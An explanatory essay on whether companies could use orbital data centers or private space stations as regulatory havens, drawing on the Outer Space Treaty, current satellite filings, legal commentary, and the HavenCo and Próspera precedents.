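# Space as a Regulatory Haven: Could Firms Escape Oversight of Dangerous Work by Moving It to Orbit or Space Settlements?

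## What the question is, and the law and plans behind it

A regulatory haven is a place where a firm can do work that its home regulators would forbid, limit or inspect, while profiting from that work elsewhere. Small islands have served as havens for banks, and ship registries with loose rules have done the same for shipowners. Outer space is a newer candidate because no country owns it and no inspector can easily visit it. Companies now plan to move two kinds of closely watched work there. One is computing for artificial intelligence in orbital data centers, which are satellites carrying computer chips whose computing power is sold or used in orbit. The other is biological and medical research aboard privately owned space stations.

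People who raise this prospect mean different things by it. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio, approved SpaceX's plan for an orbital data center. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, described the plan as a way to avoid the physical and regulatory limits on ground facilities. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* raises the possibility that AI developers could exploit unclear jurisdiction over computers in space. LaRivee and Petit (2026), in *In space, everyone can hear you stream*, go further and warn that the skies could become "a tax haven for data". A firm could escape in any one of these three ways without the other two.

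The mildest form of escape is avoiding local building permits. A data center on land needs a site, a grid connection, usually water, and neighbors willing to accept it. *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026) lists relief from land constraints, limited grid capacity and local opposition among the attractions of going to orbit. But a planning board governs the building and has little or no say over the computation inside. A firm that trains an AI model in orbit to avoid a zoning fight must still follow every law about AI models that applied to it before, so this hardly makes space a haven in the sense used here.

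A second way to escape oversight is to come under a weaker national law. Choosing where to register, locate or operate in order to fall under weaker rules is called regulatory arbitrage. Its best-known form is the flag of convenience, in which a shipowner registers a vessel in a state with light rules and little real connection to the owner. A satellite operator might look for a state that would do the same for spacecraft. A firm could escape effective law altogether only if no state had authority over the work, or if the state with authority could not or would not use it. Most of the practical worry is about weak national law, although much loose talk about lawless space is about this last case. How far either option is open to a firm depends first on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

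### Five articles of the Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty, which all the major space powers have joined, sets the basic rules for what states and their firms may do in space.

Article I makes space free for all states to explore and use, without discrimination. A state needs nobody's consent to put a computer or a laboratory in orbit, and no world body issues permits for one. The closest equivalent is the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Vale (2026) points out in *What if AI data centres were put in space?* that places in low Earth orbit are regulated internationally only indirectly, through the assignment of these frequencies, generally on a first-come, first-served basis.

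Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars any state from appropriating space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by occupying it or by any other means. On Earth, law mostly follows territory. A laboratory in Texas falls under Texas and US law because it stands in Texas. No state has territory in orbit, so three other articles of the treaty tie law to operators and objects instead.

Article VI makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private firms, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State" for private activities. In Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, the space lawyer Gregory Radisic says the United States therefore remains internationally responsible for what SpaceX does. This is clear for an American company run from America, but the treaty gives no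 test for identifying the appropriate State. It could be the state where the firm is incorporated, the one from which it controls the satellite, or both. Lawyers also disagree about how much supervision the article requires from a reluctant state.

Article VII makes every launching State liable for harm its space object does to other states or their people. A launching State is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or lends its territory or facility for the launch. The Liability Convention of 1972 specified that liability is strict for damage on the ground and depends on fault for damage in space. Lupi and de Sá e Frade note that the drafters had physical damage in mind, and that the rules were not designed to cover the losses a data center is most likely to cause, such as a data breach or an interrupted service. A launching State may therefore have to pay if a satellite lands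 on a house, but it has little or no liability under this article if a model running on the satellite helps someone commit fraud.

Article VIII is the treaty's closest equivalent to a ship's flag. The state that carries a space object on its register, called the State of registry, keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the object and any personnel aboard, so it may apply its own laws there. Under the Registration Convention, which followed in the 1970s, only a launching State may register an object, and if there are several, they must agree on which of them will do so. Lupi and de Sá e Frade treat the registry as the first layer of law for everything that follows, from licensing to data protection and sanctions. Vale is less sure that Article VIII settles much for computing, since the treaty has no explicit provisions on data, and reports that some stakeholders want regulators to recognize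 a "digital flag state".

A single satellite can involve three countries. Suppose a Canadian company orders a data center satellite and pays for its launch from Florida. The United States is a launching State because the rocket left from its territory, and it remains one whatever happens later. Canada would ordinarily be a launching State too because its company bought the launch, and it enters the satellite in its register. Two years later, the company sells the orbiting satellite to a firm in Singapore that runs it from a control room there.

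| Role under the treaty | State in the example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate State (Article VI) | Singapore, most plausibly, since the operator and its staff are there | Must authorize and supervise the activity |
| Launching State (Article VII) | United States, along with Canada | Liable for damage the satellite causes |
| State of registry (Article VIII) | Canada | Keeps jurisdiction and control over the satellite |

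Singapore took no part in the launch, so under the Registration Convention it cannot simply take over the registration. Canada has the clearest right to apply its law aboard a satellite whose owner, engineers and perhaps customers are all elsewhere. Nobody has escaped the law, since three governments have some legal authority over the satellite, but each has reason to hope that another will monitor it.

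### Where a government can refuse

A private operator ordinarily passes four points at which some government can refuse permission or attach conditions:

- **Launch license.** The launching country's authorities, in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration, check the danger that the flight poses to people and property and review the payload for safety and national security problems.
- **Radio spectrum license.** A national regulator such as the FCC assigns the frequencies over which the satellite and the ground communicate, so that users do not interfere with each other.
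- **Registration.** A launching State enters the object in its national register and reports it to the United Nations, which fixes whose jurisdiction the object carries.
- **Re-entry license.** An operator that wants to bring a capsule back intact needs approval for the descent and landing.

The fourth point matters mainly for biology, because a company running a laboratory in orbit will usually want to bring its samples and people back to Earth. A data center satellite sends its product to Earth as data and burns up in the atmosphere when it wears out.

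None of the four is meant to judge the work itself. That would require mission authorization, a government's approval of what a spacecraft will do in space, as distinct from its launch, radio use or return. The United States has long lacked a general system for this. *To ODC or not to ODC* (Christensen and Shi, 2026), a survey of the orbital data center industry for the Secure World Foundation, describes an attempt to fill the gap. In March 2026 the Office of Space Commerce, part of the Department of Commerce, proposed a voluntary certification for novel activities, including data centers. As of May, the House of Representatives had advanced no bill to give that office or any other executive agency power to regulate such activities.

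In practice, the FCC has become the main American gatekeeper for orbital data centers, although its core task is to prevent radio interference. Its control may weaken because the companies plan to send most of their traffic by laser between satellites, and Christensen and Shi observe that the coordination rules for radio do not fully cover such systems. The data must still reach the ground, however, and SpaceX's application describes laser links to its Starlink internet satellites, which would pass the traffic to authorized ground stations.

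### Plans, filings and flights

Electricity is the usual reason for wanting to put computers in orbit. Vale estimates that data centers use 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, with demand growing at 12 percent a year, and grid connections are becoming hard to get. A satellite that follows the line between day and night stays in almost constant sunlight. The commercial case does not depend on escaping regulation. If orbital computing becomes common, it will probably be for other reasons, but it could still create a regulatory haven as a side effect.

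SpaceX made the largest proposal, days before it merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a January 30 application for up to one million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km. SpaceX asked the FCC to waive its usual deployment deadlines and the surety bond that backs them. The notice covers orbits, frequencies and waivers, but not what the computers would run.

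Other companies followed, and Christensen and Shi had counted nine plans of known size by May. The main ones stood as follows in late 2026:

| Plan | Country | Satellites planned | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | United States | up to 1,000,000 | FCC approval on November 25, 2026 |
| Starcloud | United States | 88,000 | Application filed; one demonstration satellite launched |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | United States | up to 51,600 | Application filed |
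| Cowboy Space (Stampede) | United States | 20,000 | Application filed |
| Google and Planet (Suncatcher) | United States | 81 | Number from a research design; actual plans may differ |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab (Three-Body) | China | 2,800 | 12 satellites in orbit |

The remaining three plans, from China, India and Japan, total about 25 satellites. For comparison, LaRivee and Petit put the number of satellites now in orbit at nearly 18,000. Four of the nine plans are foreign, so American approval is not the only route to orbital computing, but all four come from countries with their own space agencies and laws. None has an operator in a small state with an undemanding registry.

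Orbital computing has been modest so far. On November 2, 2025, Starcloud, a startup from Washington State, launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip that AI developers use in bulk on the ground. According to Introl's *The Orbital Data Center Race*, the satellite weighed 60 kg, and in December the company used it to train NanoGPT, a very small language model, on the works of Shakespeare. Starcloud has also run Google's Gemma model in orbit. LaRivee and Petit report that Axiom Space launched its first dedicated data center nodes in January 2026. According to Forethought, the Chinese Three-Body satellites have run Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba.

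These flights show that ordinary AI hardware can work in orbit, at least for a while, but on a far smaller scale than the computing that worries regulators. Starcloud's satellite carried one H100 chip, while Meta used some 16,000 to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. No firm today could train a leading model in orbit, whatever the law allowed.

SpaceX's approval does not change this quickly. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, gives the schedule as one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX intends to move faster, and told investors in its share offering that it might begin deployment as early as 2028. Smith reports that no competitor's application had been approved by the day of the announcement, so Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space were still waiting as December approached.

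The approval is also narrower than the headline number suggests. Canales (2026) notes in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* that the FCC allowed orbits from 500 to 1,002 km but accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for orbits below 600 km, and that SpaceX plans to put nearly all the satellites higher. New rules let SpaceX avoid the bond. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned against the application, but the altitude limits do not depend on his opinion of the business.

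The FCC's limited remit matters more to the question of a haven. The agency held that it had no jurisdiction over effects on the environment and astronomy, and that it was not its role to judge the commercial prospects of orbital data centers. According to Newsweek, SpaceX must report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed, how many have communicated with Earth and how many it has taken out of service. An AI regulator would learn almost nothing from these figures, and any rule about the AI models running on the satellites would have to come from AI law.

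For biological work, the relevant plans are those for commercial space stations. The International Space Station is near the end of its life, and NASA intends to rent room on commercial stations after it. Axiom Space, Vast, Starlab Space and Blue Origin have announced designs. Under a 1998 agreement, each partner government in the present station registers the modules it supplies and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals. The partners' space agencies also decide which experiments fly. On a private station, the owner would choose the tenants, and a government could influence their experiments only through its authority over the station, the company or the people aboard.

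## The case that space will become a haven

Most people who expect space to become a regulatory haven have computers in mind, not laboratories. They include privacy lawyers, foreign policy analysts and people who worry about AI, and most of them see the prospect as a danger. Few of them argue the whole case, but their reasoning fits together as a chain of five premises:

1. Firms gain from lighter rules and will move their work to get them.
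2. States compete to offer such rules.
3. The state that registers a satellite, and not the country where its users live, decides which law governs the computing aboard.
4. No inspector can board a satellite to see what it is doing.
5. Only force could stop an operator that refused to obey.

If all five hold, a firm can choose a lenient government, do work in orbit that stricter governments forbid, and sell the results to customers in those stricter countries.

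### Why firms would go and governments would let them

In *Elon Musk*, an interview from February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk, the head of SpaceX, whether companies would cover Nevada in solar panels before they went to orbit. Musk replied that they would need permits, and invited Patel to try getting them. When Patel concluded that space was "really a regulatory play", Musk said that it was harder to expand on the ground than in space, then turned to the advantages of constant sunlight. Fortune (2026), reporting on the interview, listed red tape, along with energy and land, among the reasons to expect orbit to be cheaper.

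Musk also described a smaller move of the same kind. While building a data center in Memphis, his company xAI ran into permit trouble over its gas turbines in Tennessee, so it put the power plant across the border in Mississippi and ran high-voltage lines a few miles back. This is a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, although the rules concerned power plants rather than AI models.

However, permits can affect the work itself. Tsui and Martin (2026), in *The earthly limits of data centre resistance*, cite a count of 48 American projects, worth $156 billion, that local opposition blocked or stalled in 2025. Most residents object to noise, pollution and higher electricity bills, but some have begun to object to what the computers are for. Ypsilanti Township in Michigan opposed a data center that would serve nuclear research at Los Alamos, for what Tsui and Martin see as moral as well as economic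 reasons. A township that can block the building has a crude veto over the computing, which it would lose if the data center were in orbit. Tsui and Martin doubt that orbital data centers are feasible, but they think regulators, like protesters, have limited reach beyond Earth.

Debevoise's *The New Space Race* (2026), a law firm's briefing for investors, describes governments as racing to attract investment in space while taking opposite approaches to regulation. The United States is speeding up launch licenses and environmental reviews, while the European Union has proposed a Space Act with new authorization, technical and environmental requirements. People who expect space to become a haven will think the European plan makes the problem worse, because a firm gains more from moving when the rules differ more. Cummings's *Flagging Out* (2024) reports that satellite companies already face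 accusations of seeking radio licenses from foreign governments to get them sooner.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that moving to orbit also simplifies approval. A company on the ground must take every new data center through several layers of approval, while a satellite operator deals with one national system once and can then keep launching. In this account, the US government offers the easy terms, so the competition premise could hold even without an obscure island registry.

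### Ali's "orbital regulatory arbitrage"

Lighter rules in one country help a firm only if they displace the rules of the countries where it does business. *The Cloud Above the Clouds*, an October 2026 paper by Muhammad Rabeet Ali of the University of London, argues that they might. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026), Ali argues that the drafters of space law had in mind a few states launching a few objects for public purposes. More than 14,000 active satellites are now in orbit, and most belong to a single company that launches from one country and serves customers in many others.

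Ali argues that orbital data centers strain the treaty rules on state responsibility, liability and registration, which all assume a physical object and a government closely involved with it. These centers move data storage and processing, which governments guard closely, to a place where no government is sovereign. If states do not act, Ali sees a risk of "orbital regulatory arbitrage", in which the choice of registry rather than the location of users determines which law governs the world's data.

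Suppose a company serves German customers with an AI model that runs on computers in a Frankfurt data center. German and EU law apply to the data center because it is in Germany, and German officials can enter it. The company then moves the computers to a satellite registered in a country with no AI law. Article VIII gives that country jurisdiction over them. Germany can still regulate what companies sell to Germans, but it loses the jurisdiction it had because the computers were on its territory.

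Only a launching State may register a satellite, but a country can ordinarily qualify as one because one of its companies bought the launch, even if the country has no rockets. A multinational firm could therefore influence which country registers its satellite by choosing which subsidiary orders the launch, if the other launching States agreed.

Practicing lawyers have raised a similar worry about privacy law. National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) observes that privacy rules depend on where the person is, where the company is established and where the data is processed. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth every 90 to 120 minutes, so the place of processing keeps changing. The article describes a typical deployment in which one company builds the satellite, another launches it and a third supplies the AI. The launch site, the registry and the operator's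 headquarters are in three different countries, and the customers are almost everywhere. If the AI handles someone's personal data unlawfully, the victim must first work out who is responsible and under which law. It is not even settled whether sending European data to orbit counts as an international transfer. Lowy Institute's *The cloud is moving into orbit and geopolitics will follow* also treats it as an open question whose laws cover a satellite used to sell cloud services across several regions.

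Unlike Ali, who worries that the wrong country's law might apply, LaRivee and Petit worry that none might. They imagine a company with Gulf investors that routes data across both an American and a Chinese satellite network. They argue that the server's location would then be irrelevant and that an opaque corporate contract would govern the data. The registration premise supports only Ali's concern.

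### Sharma's "legal ghost ships"

Even a strict government can enforce its rules only if it can find out what a firm is doing. Vishal Sharma, an AI governance advocate who specializes in privacy and cyber law, doubts that any government could do so in orbit. In *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance*, a March 2026 commentary in JURIST, Sharma imagines a data breach on a SpaceX server 500 km up. The United States has jurisdiction over the hardware, and Indian or European privacy law still covers the data because it belongs to people there. But no court on the ground can seize the server, and no treaty obliges the United States to enforce another country's privacy law.

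Sharma concludes that companies are building "legal ghost ships", powerful processors that stay permanently offshore, beyond the reach of any democratic audit or subpoena. Governments could not easily inspect them, sanction them or shut them down. Sharma thinks poorer countries would suffer most, because they would come to depend on orbital AI they had no part in governing. Sharma adds that several regulators, left unnamed, privately admit they cannot inspect or seize a computer in orbit.

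Sharma's commentary is mistaken in saying that Article VI keeps a satellite under the supervision of its launching State. The article gives that duty to the "appropriate State", which need not be a launching State, as the example of the satellite sold to Singapore showed. This correction weakens the haven view because the appropriate State may have the operator's staff within reach, but it also partly supports that view because it leaves open which State is the appropriate one. The mistake does not affect Sharma's point about seizing the server.

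Inspection would also be difficult regardless of Article VI. When a system is on the ground, regulators and customers can examine it, review its training data and check its security. According to National Law Review, outsiders cannot do this with hardware in orbit or confirm that an operator has deleted data, so they have to rely on remote analysis and the operator's assurances. The article warns companies that an ordinary contractual right to audit is effectively unenforceable in orbit because it assumes physical access.

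Forethought counts the same isolation as a benefit. A satellite has no staff to bribe, no USB ports and no maintenance visits, so an AI model would be much harder to steal from one. These features would also keep out inspectors. To guard against tampering before launch, an operator might even send up the computers empty and transmit the model later over an encrypted link. A government that examined such a satellite on the launch pad would find chips but no model.

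### The castle on the hill

A government that knows a firm is breaking the law still has to make it stop. A reader who commented on Forethought's work in May 2026 suspected that the difficulty of doing this in orbit was part of the appeal of orbital data centers, and compared one to a castle on top of the biggest hill. In the commenter's view, the operator could do business with anyone on Earth, and only a military strike could prevent it. This would give the operator considerable political power and a way around many laws, including AI regulation.

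If a company on the ground ignores an order, the government can usually enforce it by entering the company's building, cutting off the electricity or taking away the machines. None of these steps works on a satellite that makes its own power hundreds of kilometers up. The government would have to attack the satellite or give in, and an attack could scatter debris. Enough debris could set off Kessler syndrome, a chain of collisions that makes whole orbits unusable for everyone, including the attacking government.

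Some of Forethought's findings on space weapons seem to strengthen the castle argument. An anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars, while replacing a satellite costs a few million, and the debris threatens the attacker's own spacecraft. Vehicles that approach and disable satellites at close range avoid the debris, but they have to maneuver to each target, while the owner of a large constellation can launch replacements in batches. However, Forethought was considering hostile states, not police action against a company. It also judges that a data center is easier to destroy in orbit than on the ground. This is compatible with the castle argument, which depends on governments being unwilling to shoot, whether or not they are able to.

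### A modest claim and a strong one

These arguments support two different conclusions. One is that some rules weaken when work moves to orbit, because a statute no longer applies, a regulator lacks clear authority, or a firm comes under a more lenient government. The stronger one is that no state can act against the operator at all. Sharma's commentary shifts from the first to the second, beginning with American jurisdiction over the satellite and ending with machines that no subpoena can reach.

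The modest claim is older than the plans for orbital data centers, and some of its supporters welcome what it predicts. In *Keep Environmental Red Tape Out of Outer Space*, Ellis (2021) sided with SpaceX in a court case brought by Viasat, arguing that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, does not apply in outer space. American courts presume that a statute applies only within US jurisdiction unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. That presumption could also limit other laws written without space in mind.

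The gap in US mission authorization also supports the modest claim. According to *Space Capitalism Has a Permission Problem*, no US agency has clear jurisdiction over orbital data centers.

Forethought cautiously concedes that AI developers "could potentially exploit jurisdictional ambiguities around compute in space". Its report is mainly about cost and engineering, and does not specify which ambiguities or rules are involved. The concession carries some weight because Forethought was trying to separate hype from reality and had no case to make about regulation. But Forethought claims only that an opportunity may exist, and it does not expect orbital computing to be a meaningful share of all computing before 2030.

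The modest claim depends mainly on the premise about registration. If a firm's choice of registry determines which law governs its computing, the firm can escape a strict rule without breaking any law. If the law depends instead on where the firm or its customers are, changing registries gains the firm little. The modest claim would then rest only on the few statutes that don't apply in space and the fact that inspection is harder there.

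The strong claim assumes that only force could stop a defiant operator. That would be true only if governments had no other leverage over the firm, such as executives to arrest, bank accounts to freeze or ground stations to close. Registration hardly matters to this claim, because an operator that could defy every government would not need a lenient one. A firm that registers in a lenient country, however, must keep that country's goodwill. Showing that firms can choose their regulators would therefore do little to show that they can operate without any.

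Nearly all of this reasoning concerns computers, and it only partly applies to a private laboratory in orbit. The owner of a space station could also look for a lenient registry, and an inspector would also struggle to get aboard, but the comparison is weaker because a laboratory has to bring samples and people back to Earth.

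## The case that the law follows the firm, and that Earth offers better havens

The comment that compared an orbital data center to a castle on a hill drew several replies from other readers of Forethought's work. One pointed out that the operator and its employees would still be on Earth. Another listed what a government could do without touching the satellite: fine the company, sanction it or take its principals to court. A third thought the data center would be safe only if it ran by itself and even its owner could not stop it. As long as people on the ground control the machines, a government can pressure those people.

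Lupi and de Sá e Frade, lawyers who advise satellite operators, similarly write that orbital data centers are still subject to regulation. They expect that having too many regulators is a likelier problem than having too few, because companies from several countries will build and run a constellation together, and each country may claim authority over it.

A separate objection is that even if some firms want weak rules, they would look for them on Earth, where they can choose among many countries. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the law follows the firm, because if a government could always reach its companies, a lenient country would be no more use to them than orbit. Two havens that people have tried, a data center on a sea platform and a special economic zone in Honduras, give some idea of how far each argument holds.

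### Jurisdiction by nationality and by effects

A government can claim authority over a data center outside its territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the two most relevant principles of international law. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Under the territorial principle, it may regulate conduct inside its borders and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects inside them. Lawyers call this authority over outside conduct effects jurisdiction.

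In the earlier example, a company moves its computers from Frankfurt to a satellite registered in a country with no AI law. If the company is American and bills its German customers through a German subsidiary, three governments can still make demands of it.

| Government | Basis of its claim | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| State of registry | Jurisdiction over the satellite under Article VIII | The registration and any license it has issued |
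| United States | Nationality of the company and its American staff | Headquarters, executives and bank accounts |
| Germany | Effects on people in Germany | The subsidiary, customers' payments and access to the German market |

Control over market access can give governments strong influence over companies. According to Lupi and de Sá e Frade, the current draft of the EU Space Act would let certain companies supply space-based data in the European Union only if it came from satellites in the Union's own register. It is unclear whether the rule would cover the output of an AI model running in orbit, but any company it did cover would be at a disadvantage if it used a lenient foreign registry.

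Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim does not guarantee control. Whether a government can get the data or stop the computing depends on its power to enforce, its agreements with other governments and the company's cooperation. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever they store it. A small country with no such company inside its borders may have an equally good claim but no way to enforce it.

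Richardson and colleagues also tried to measure how far a government's authority over its own companies extends abroad. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States and recorded who operated each one. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value, and 56 percent by value among projects with a reported AI use. Chinese companies operated 5 percent by value, which is probably an underestimate because information from China is scarce. The figures are rough because investment value stands in for computing power and the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 percent of the total. Still, American companies, which Washington can give orders to, operate a large part of the computing on other countries' soil.

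The same reasoning applies to most of the planned orbital data centers. One reader of Forethought's work assumed that US federal rules would bind SpaceX's satellites because SpaceX is an American company, and expected legislators to close obvious loopholes if the business grew. The reader worried that an AI company might set up in the country with the weakest AI rules, but noted that a company with data centers on the ground could do the same.

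A company can incorporate abroad cheaply, but moving its owners, engineers and customers is expensive, and if it leaves them behind, its old government can still act against it. The nationality principle therefore works best against large firms with a great deal to lose, and less well where a government has little interest in using it. A sailor who joined the discussion warned that shipowners get around the law all the time, partly because governments lack the money and political will to police ships far from land.

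The nationality principle permits a government to regulate its companies abroad, but it does not by itself extend any particular statute to orbit or to Honduras.

### The jurisdiction-shopping objection

Another reader of Forethought's report thought that the regulatory arguments mostly favored data centers on the ground, because a company there can choose among jurisdictions. Plenty of places have no neighbors to object, or have officials who care more about the investment than about the neighbors. A satellite operator must get launch and spectrum licenses, and this reader thought the United States was basically the only place to get them. The reader thought it unlikely that Europe or India would launch often enough and license lightly enough to compete.

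Others added that regulation in orbit may not stay light. Once orbital data centers are a big business, regulators will have reason to impose more requirements on them, and concern is already growing about crowded orbits and the effect of burning satellites on the upper atmosphere. A company that wants room and light rules could try federal land, an empty desert, the open ocean or even Antarctica before it tried space. SpaceX also couldn't easily move its rockets to a country with looser rules, because American law forbids it to export rocket technology without permission.

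"Only one choice" is too strong, because China has its own data center satellites. But a company from outside China that wants many cheap launches depends on very few governments, while on land it can put a data center in almost any country that has power and a cable.

The objection offers less reassurance about what happens in orbit. A firm may have few licensing authorities to choose from, but it may find that none of them, like the FCC, asks about its work. The objection also doesn't apply to a company that goes to orbit for the sunlight and happens to be lightly regulated there.

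Orbit also has one advantage over even the friendliest country, where police could still enter the site if the government changed its mind. A firm that fears its host government, or fears that stronger countries will pressure its host, might pay extra to be out of reach. In 2000, a group of American entrepreneurs started a business based on that idea.

### HavenCo, the data haven at sea

Sealand is a former anti-aircraft platform on two concrete legs, built by Britain seven miles off the English coast during the Second World War. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it a principality. In 1968 a British court acquitted him of firearms charges because the platform stood outside British territorial waters. Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, tells the platform's history from government files, company papers and the founders'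 accounts.

Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, two programmers with strong libertarian views, wanted to create a data haven, a place that would store information other countries' laws forbade. They first considered the Caribbean island of Anguilla, but it banned pornography and gambling, and its courts could close a company. On Sealand they hoped to combine good computers with almost no regulation. Their company, HavenCo, launched in 2000 with a cover story in *Wired* and forecast up to $65 million in revenue by the end of its third year. Lackey expected to have servers on ships, on the moon and on orbiting satellites within ten years.

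To keep governments out, the founders planned network links to several countries in case Britain cut one, guards with heavy machine guns, and server rooms full of nitrogen that nobody could enter without breathing gear. If attackers got through, the staff could destroy the machines. The business plan also included a fallback of accepting British law and carrying on as an ordinary British hosting company.

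Britain never attacked. The nitrogen rooms did not exist, and HavenCo did not show visitors the servers in the south tower because there was hardly anything there. The company that provided the cable link to England went bankrupt, which led to a two-month outage. HavenCo fell back on a satellite link about as fast as a good home connection of the time. Lackey estimated that hosting there cost ten times as much as on land. HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites.

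Grimmelmann gives a persuasive account of why so few came. If a company stores its email on Sealand to keep it from courts, a judge can't reach the servers but can still reach the company and order it to produce anything it controls. American courts can similarly jail swindlers for contempt until they bring back money hidden in offshore trusts. To be safe, the whole company has to move offshore, and then it can't do much business. Gambling firms that talked to HavenCo found they had to incorporate in a country to take payments there, and once they had, they usually bought their hosting there too.

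Other potential customers had cheaper options. A website that broke European hate speech laws could use an American host, and a gambling site that broke American law could use a European one. HavenCo's only publicly confirmed client, the Tibetan government in exile, later moved to a hosting company in Arkansas. Professional criminals could rent servers with stolen credit cards. This supports the jurisdiction-shopping objection, because customers who wanted different rules found them in ordinary countries at normal prices.

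However, HavenCo's host, Sealand, put an end to the company. In 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed to stream films from Sealand, showing each legally bought DVD to one viewer at a time. The Bates family refused because they feared the United States would press Britain to act against them, and they wanted Sealand to look respectable. Lackey complained that HavenCo faced more restrictions than an American internet provider. That November, Sealand offered to take over the company and restructure its debts. By Lackey's account, Sealand broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept the servers, which amounted to nationalization. He said Sealand owed him $220,000. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this and says he too put much into HavenCo and got almost nothing back.

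Lackey had no good remedy. To recover his money, he would have had to persuade a foreign court that it had authority over Sealand, and a court with that authority could also have applied its own country's laws to HavenCo's customers. Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law, though he does not deny that governments have power over banks and internet providers, which earlier writers had blamed for the failure. HavenCo needed a host with courts and institutions that would keep the host's promises, and such hosts tend to have other kinds of laws too.

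HavenCo is good evidence that moving only the hardware gains a firm little. It is weaker evidence about what an orbital operator could get from a lenient registry. Neither Britain nor the United States recognized Sealand, while a satellite's State of registry would be a recognized country with rights under the Outer Space Treaty. HavenCo also needed outsiders who would pay for evasion. An AI company that wanted to train a forbidden model in orbit would not need outside customers, at least until it had something to sell. But it would still need staff, investors and banks, and it would depend on a host government that had its own reasons to give in to pressure.

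### Gene therapy in Próspera

Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, has attracted more business and started with a much firmer legal foundation. It is one of Honduras's Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish), where investors could set many of their own rules, run their own courts and collect their own taxes. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article hostile to the zones, traces them to a 2011 constitutional change that drew on the American economist Paul Romer's idea of charter cities.

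The Supreme Court struck down that first version in October 2012. Two months later Congress removed four judges who had opposed it. In 2013 Congress passed a new constitutional amendment and a law creating the present zones. Próspera was the first to open, and its backers included venture funds led by Peter Thiel and Sam Altman.

Biotechnology companies came to Próspera for its rules. Its organizers advertise its "flexible" regulation, according to Fattorini (2025), in *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging*. Minicircle, a company from Austin, Texas, set up a clinical site in Próspera in 2021 for an early gene therapy trial that also had a site in Austin. By December 2023, visitors had traveled to Roatán for the company's injections, which make the body produce more of the protein follistatin, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical Tourists Go to Honduras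 for a Supposed Fountain of Youth* (2023). A second company, Unlimited Bio, incorporated in Próspera in 2024.

The trials are real but small. Minicircle is testing follistatin together with klotho, another protein linked to aging. Tundra Space's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy* describes a plan to enroll 30 healthy volunteers aged 50 to 80, with no placebo group, starting in December 2025. DecenTrialz's *CALM-AF-AI* describes a 12-person trial by Unlimited, also without random assignment. Such trials can reveal serious side effects but can't show convincingly that a treatment slows aging.

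The results may also be of limited use elsewhere. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in America, and Pharmaceutical Technology reports that even Unlimited's chief executive, Ivan Morgunov, questions whether the FDA would accept data from Próspera. Medical tourism may be the better business. Morgunov says that most of his patients come from outside Honduras. A haven that serves medical tourists does not need its treatments approved in stricter countries, because patients travel to the haven to receive them.

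In September 2024, Honduras's Supreme Court ruled that the law behind the ZEDEs had been unconstitutional from the beginning. *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) describes the zones as still legally void. Yet Próspera has kept operating. The two trials were registered after the ruling, and in July 2026 the zone agreed to collaborate on biotechnology with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026).

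Money may be one reason for the stalemate. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) puts the investors' international arbitration claim against Honduras at $10.7 billion. Honduras rejoined the World Bank's center for investment disputes on August 16, 2026, after almost two years away, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026). Próspera's investors can ask arbitrators to make a recognized state pay for reversing its decision. HavenCo had no such option, and Lackey could not sue his host without ruining his own business.

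The dispute escalated in September, when Próspera swore in its own "civil prosecutor". *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (Quintero, 2026) reported that the state attorney, Dagoberto Aspra, responded with a criminal complaint accusing two men linked to the zone of treason and usurping public functions. Aspra argued that no appointment under the void law was valid, and said the arbitrators would come in October to inspect the investments. Próspera replied by proposing talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Honduras can send prosecutors to Roatán, which it could not do with a satellite, but it has not closed the clinics so far.

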